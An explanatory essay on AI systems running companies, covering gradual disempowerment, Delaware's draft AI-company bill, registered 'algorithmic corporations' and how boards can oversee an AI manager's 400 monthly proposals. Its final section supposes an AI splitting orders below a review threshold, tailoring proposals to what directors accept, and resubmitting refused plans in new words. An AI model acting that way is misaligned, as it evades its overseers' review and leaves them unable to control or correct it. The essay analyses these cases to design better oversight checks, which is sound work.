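Companies and governments have had to give some attention to ordinary people because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, companies and governments will have less reason to serve people, even though each replacement may make sense to whoever makes it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in an existential catastrophe, a disaster from which humanity never recovers. They think it could happen without a hostile AI system or any single great advance in AI.

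The worry is that people will keep a company's shares and board seats while AI systems make its decisions. A legislature might respond with a human-ownership quota, which requires people to own at least a set share of a company, or a human-office quota, which requires a person to hold a given post or make a given decision. A company that AI runs in practice could satisfy both.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters much less for a single company than for the fate of humanity. Cigna's software, for example, only compared treatments with a list of diagnoses, yet it left the company's doctors with little to decide.

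### What AI systems run in late 2026

At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna decides on stock, prices and daily operations, and hires the staff. The shop opened in April 2026 to test how much of a retail business AI can manage, according to Quinn (2026) in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

AI systems have also received titles, but these are a poor guide to what the systems decide. Luna, for example, runs a shop without one. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) mentions that by 2024 International Holding Company, a large group in the United Arab Emirates, was using an AI system as a board observer. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement.

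Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies, already requires a corporation's directors to be human. Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director or officer. In November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that the state was unlikely to pass any AI regulation before the legislature's December deadline.

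In September, Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a law confirming that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The second part may be more useful because it concerns the people who delegate to AI. A ban like Ohio's keeps an AI system off the board, but the human directors could still approve everything the system proposes.

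### Companies without human owners

Some lawyers think American law already allows software to run a company that nobody owns. The argument comes from law professor Shawn Bayern and concerns the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can set most of its rules by private agreement.

Suppose a programmer forms an LLC and is its only member. She adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a program decides. She then transfers the program and some money to the company and resigns, leaving no one who can change the agreement. If the company survives her departure, the program controls a company that can own property and sign contracts, although the program is not a legal person.

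Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, explains that Bayern relied on the fact that the rules on forming an LLC do not explicitly require human agency. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, extended the argument to other kinds of company. LoPucki warned that people would use these "algorithmic entities" to commit crimes and escape responsibility, and urged legislatures to prevent them.

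Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied that the statutes do not allow this, because an LLC that loses its last member has to wind up, and an operating agreement cannot keep it going for a program to run. His view seems closer to what legislators intended, since they wrote these statutes to organise relations between owners. But the answer matters less than it might seem, because the programmer can remain the member, collect the profits and never look at what the program does.

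In a 2025 article for the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax abuse, Knobel considers a person who truthfully registers a company and then lets AI alone control it. If the founder has no technical background and simply paid for the service, Knobel argues, it would be unreasonable to say that the founder controls the company. By contrast, someone who has a program buy gold whenever the price falls below a set level still controls what happens, because they chose the rule.

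An AI system might also register the company. Knobel compares the result with an old way of hiding an owner. John sets up company A, which sets up company B, and John then transfers his shares in A to B. The two companies now own each other, and no human appears in the chain of ownership. Investigators can still find John because he signs the contracts and manages the bank accounts. If an AI system did both, they might not find a human behind the companies.

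Knobel proposes treating anyone who benefits from such a company, especially financially, as a beneficial owner. Registries would then need information on its bank accounts, dividends and other payments. This would probably identify a founder who takes the profits, and could give victims someone to sue. It would not show who makes the decisions. The small shareholders of the Lagos soap factory, for example, received all their dividends but decided almost nothing.

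### Delaware's AI company

Several states recognise companies governed through blockchain software, but Delaware may go further and let an AI agent be a company's legal manager. A draft bill from June, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, and test it under state supervision for 30 months. Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November, according to Quinn. A state representative told Spotlight Delaware, a local news organisation, that the legislature would not consider it until 2027.

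Each AIC would have exactly one owner, its member, and an AI agent as its manager. The draft divides the powers between them:

| | Member | AI manager |
|---|---|---|
| Daily business | Runs it only while there is no AI manager | Runs it |
| Profits | May pay them out | May pay them out |
| Lawsuits to enforce the AIC's rights | The only one who may start them | – |
| The AI system | Chooses it and may change its abilities and training | – |
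| Closing the company | May do so at any time | – |

On paper, the member is in a much stronger position than Ms Sabo at Quay Storage, who could not revoke her proxy. The draft also rules out Bayern's route, because an AIC without a member must dissolve.

However, the member can be a Delaware company instead of a human. During the test, only companies and other entities could apply, so no AIC would have a human as its direct owner. The member could be an LLC, and the certificate that creates a Delaware LLC does not have to name its owners. One AIC may not be the member of another, but that rule alone would not stop an AIC from buying the LLC that owns it, which would recreate John's circle. The committee that admits companies to the test could refuse such an arrangement if it noticed. The draft requires a human contact, but that person does not have to own anything.

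Delaware would also require an AIC's manager to be an AI agent. If an AIC lost its manager, the member would have 30 days to appoint another, after which a court could dissolve the AIC if it still had none. A member who wanted people to manage the business instead would have to move it into another kind of company.

The draft gives the member conflicting incentives about how closely to watch the AI. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, its main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join the test was a shield against liability. Under the draft, the member does not owe the AIC's debts merely by being its member. But the member must add money whenever necessary to keep the AIC's assets above its liabilities, and creditors can enforce this duty.

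Suppose an AIC has 1 million and its AI manager plans something with a 10% chance of causing 20 million of damage. If the shield prevails, the member can lose only the 1 million, an expected loss of 100,000. If the duty to add money prevails, the member might have to cover the whole 20 million, an expected loss of 2 million. Paying 500,000 to have an expert check the plan makes sense for the member only in the second case. The member is also liable for fraud, and for business that it knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose, but a reckless plan may involve neither.

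Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a ban would fail and push AI businesses offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. An AIC would improve on an anonymous program by keeping a log of its activities, telling the people it deals with what it is, and having money for them to claim. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* sees the catch in their roles: Patibanda-Sanchez, as Delaware's secretary of state, would run the test, and Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership that is developing the framework.

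Delaware also has a financial interest in the plan. Companies registered there pay more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees, about a third of the state's revenue, and the secretary of state has said that a new kind of company would add to this. In October, James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

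Quinn reports that the bill would exempt many of the records from Delaware's freedom of information law, which could make abuses harder to find. Virgin America's rivals read its contracts, and journalists exposed Cigna's reviews, but outsiders would have less information under this bill.

### A registered owner for every AI agent

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Identifiable humans would have to own every A-corp, and a change of owner would take effect only once a public registry recorded it. This amounts to a human-ownership quota of 100%, with better disclosure than in Delaware's draft.

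AI systems would run the A-corp with a digital key. The law would treat an action as the company's only if it carried a valid signature from that key or from a more limited token issued by the key's holder. One agent's token might let it spend up to $100, while another's might only let it read files. If an agent broke into a computer network, investigators could trace its token to the key, the key to the A-corp, and the A-corp to its human owner.

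Arbel and colleagues want victims to be able to find a responsible human, but they do not expect the A-corp's owner to supervise everything its AI managers do. Instead, they want the managers to have a reason to obey the law even when no human is watching. Almost any goal requires computing power and money, so managers that want to keep the A-corp's assets will try to avoid having to pay damages. AI agents would have to show A-corp credentials before making economically significant transactions, and businesses would have to check them, because voluntary registration would probably miss the agents that cause the most trouble.

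They also answer the gradual disempowerment objection. They argue that AI will take over much of the economy whether or not A-corps exist, and that without A-corps the returns may go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments can tax the assets of A-corps and redistribute the money. People would still have the vote, and could ban AI from critical sectors or limit an A-corp's size according to its record of trustworthiness.

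This answer deals well with concerns about money, because a registered company is easier to tax than an anonymous program. It is less convincing on power, because it relies on voters to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over governments as well as companies, so the answer assumes part of what is in dispute, which is whether voters will keep that influence.

The human owner's power is also uncertain. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues accept that an owner might take all the money out of an A-corp and close it. They suggest an owner might instead pay a successful AI manager a kind of salary by letting it use some of the assets for its own goals. But an owner who had handed over the only key might need a court's help to do either, because the A-corp cannot legally act without a valid signature.

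Fagan discusses AI that has no traceable owner. A program could collect news articles, email them to subscribers, receive their payments and pay for its own servers. If every record of its owner disappeared, it would keep running. Some owners might hide their ownership deliberately, because the state cannot easily tax income that it cannot trace to anyone. This differs from the nominee cases, in which people supplied a false owner to meet a legal requirement for a certain kind of owner, because here the real owner profits when the program appears to have no owner at all.

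Fagan would assign such programs an owner under old property rules. A program would belong to its creator if someone can trace it to them, or to the sole user of the server it runs on. If it runs untraceably on a large cloud service, it would belong to whoever first gains access to it and takes control, and the government could offer a bounty if the program is not otherwise worth taking. These rules would make someone liable for tax, but they would not require the new owner to make any decisions.

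Brensing proposes placing each AI system in an operating company with a fixed purpose, inside a holding company that people control. The holding company would bear the ultimate liability, and people could reverse the arrangement. A pilot version using European limited companies is in development. Brensing observes that as AI systems grow more autonomous, the people who are legally responsible have less to do with the decisions. The holding company's directors could have the same problem if they knew only what the operating company's AI told them.

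### How far the comparison with nominees goes

Two of the ways around earlier laws, passive owners and powerless officeholders, apply to AI almost unchanged. Such people can lose control without any secret agreement or deception. The investors in Lagos each had too little at stake to check on the managers. An owner satisfied with the dividends from her AI-run company may check just as little, even if she owns all of it.

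Nominee agreements and contractual control are harder to compare with an AI system's control of a company. Northgate could lend Ms Sabo money, take a pledge over her shares and sue her if she disobeyed. An AI system has no legal standing to do any of this. If a human owner dismisses it, it cannot sue to get its job back or claim the shares. AICs and A-corps would narrow this difference by giving AI managers a company's property and contracts to work with. In Delaware, though, only the member could sue to enforce the AIC's rights, so the AI manager could not enforce them against the member.

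The supplier of the AI system, however, is a legal person and has all the powers that the system lacks. Suppose a shipping company runs on a rented AI system, and the supplier may alter it, raise the price or withdraw it at a month's notice. The shipping company's human owners would then depend on the supplier much as TikTok's joint venture may depend on ByteDance for its algorithm. Regulators know how to handle this, because an actual-control test can take account of supply contracts. Such a test is harder to apply when no person or company gives the AI its orders.

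The best objection to comparing human owners with nominees is that the owners delegate by choice and can change their minds. An owner who hires an AI manager, likes the results and could replace it at any time has not obviously lost anything. She is more like the silent partner in Lagos, who kept his income and could dismiss the managers, than like a nominee.

But she may find it hard to take control back. After five years she may have no employees who know the suppliers or understand the accounts. Competition can also make it too expensive. Suppose it costs an AI-run company 9 to deliver a parcel and a human-run company 10, and competition has pushed the price down to 9.50. An owner who puts people back in charge loses 0.50 on every parcel. Even if every owner in the industry is legally free to do this, none may be able to afford it. A human-office quota might help, because it would impose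 the same cost on all of them, at least until customers turned to companies in countries without one.

The quota for women council heads in Birbhum seems to have changed what the councils built, even though many of the women relied on their husbands. The women wanted different things from the men and had some power to act on that. A human director could influence an AI-run company in the same way, but only on questions where the director has a view and notices that the AI is doing something else.

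Formal title can be valuable too. Chinachem's nominee kept the bank shares it held, and some Emirati nominees had a plausible claim to theirs. The human owners of an AI-run company would at least be entitled to its profits and to whatever remained when it closed. A human-ownership quota could therefore ensure that the income from such companies went to humans, but it wouldn't ensure that the income was widely shared, because one billionaire could meet the quota by owning all of them.

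These arrangements may be harder to discover when an AI manages the company. Several of the earlier ones became public because people fell out, divorced or confessed. An AI manager has no former spouse who might reveal the arrangement, and an owner who is satisfied with it has no reason to report it. However, software can record everything it does, and Delaware's draft would require the manager to document each action in a signed record. Those records would show what the AI did, but not whether the owner had understood it.

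### Four hundred proposals a month

Suppose seven people own all the shares in a food wholesaler, and five of them are its directors. An AI system handles buying, pricing, hiring and credit. It sends the board 400 proposals a month, and the board approves them all. The company would satisfy any human-ownership quota, and also a rule requiring people to fill the board and approve every decision.

How much attention each proposal gets depends on how the directors work:

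| How the board reviews proposals | Total working time | Time per proposal | Directors who see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five meet for four hours | 20 hours | 36 seconds | 5 |
| They divide the proposals and spend four hours each | 20 hours | 3 minutes | 1 |
| They divide the proposals and work full time, 160 hours each | 800 hours | 2 hours | 1 |
| All five meet for four hours and discuss only the 20 largest | 20 hours | 12 minutes for 20, none for 380 | 5 for 20, none for 380 |

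In thirty-six seconds, 30 times as long as Cigna's doctors spent on a claim, a director could read only about 150 words. Three minutes would be enough to read a whole short proposal, but not to ring another supplier to compare prices. Two hours would allow a proper check, but the company would then be paying five people to repeat much of the work it had given to the AI.

Concentrating on the 20 largest proposals is probably the most sensible approach, and human boards do something similar with human managers. But it works only if the directors control what counts as large. If they review every purchase above 50,000, and the AI splits an order for 1 million into 25 orders of 40,000, they review none of it. The AI might do this without intending to avoid review, simply because smaller deliveries are cheaper to store.

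The perfect approval record does not show who is deciding. Perhaps the proposals are good, or nobody reads them. The AI may also have learned what the directors will accept and stopped proposing anything else, as Aghion and Tirole warned a subordinate might. In that case, the directors' wishes still shape the business. The directors could check this by changing their instructions. If they said they no longer wanted to give credit to new restaurants, the next month's proposals should change.

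An outsider could also test the directors by planting proposals with known mistakes. Suppose the directors catch four out of 20. If 2% of the AI's real proposals are bad, or eight a month, the directors would miss about 77 of the 96 bad proposals each year at that rate. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the mistakes cost and how many a human manager would have made.

An inspector who wanted to know who runs the wholesaler would need some other facts as well:

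- who set the goals that the AI pursues, and when the directors last changed them;
- whether the directors see any figures that the AI did not prepare, such as bank statements or an auditor's count of the stock;
- whether the AI drops a plan after a refusal or keeps sending it back in new words until it passes;
- whether the company could trade for a month without the AI, and whether anyone has tried;
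- whether the owners can replace the AI themselves or need the supplier's consent.

Suppose the directors set the goals every January, visit the warehouse, and ran the company without the AI for a week last spring. They could reasonably claim to be in charge, even if they approved all 400 of the AI's proposals this month. But if they have never changed the goals, get all their information from the AI, and no longer employ anyone who could place an order without it, the AI is running the company. The share register and board minutes could be identical in both cases.
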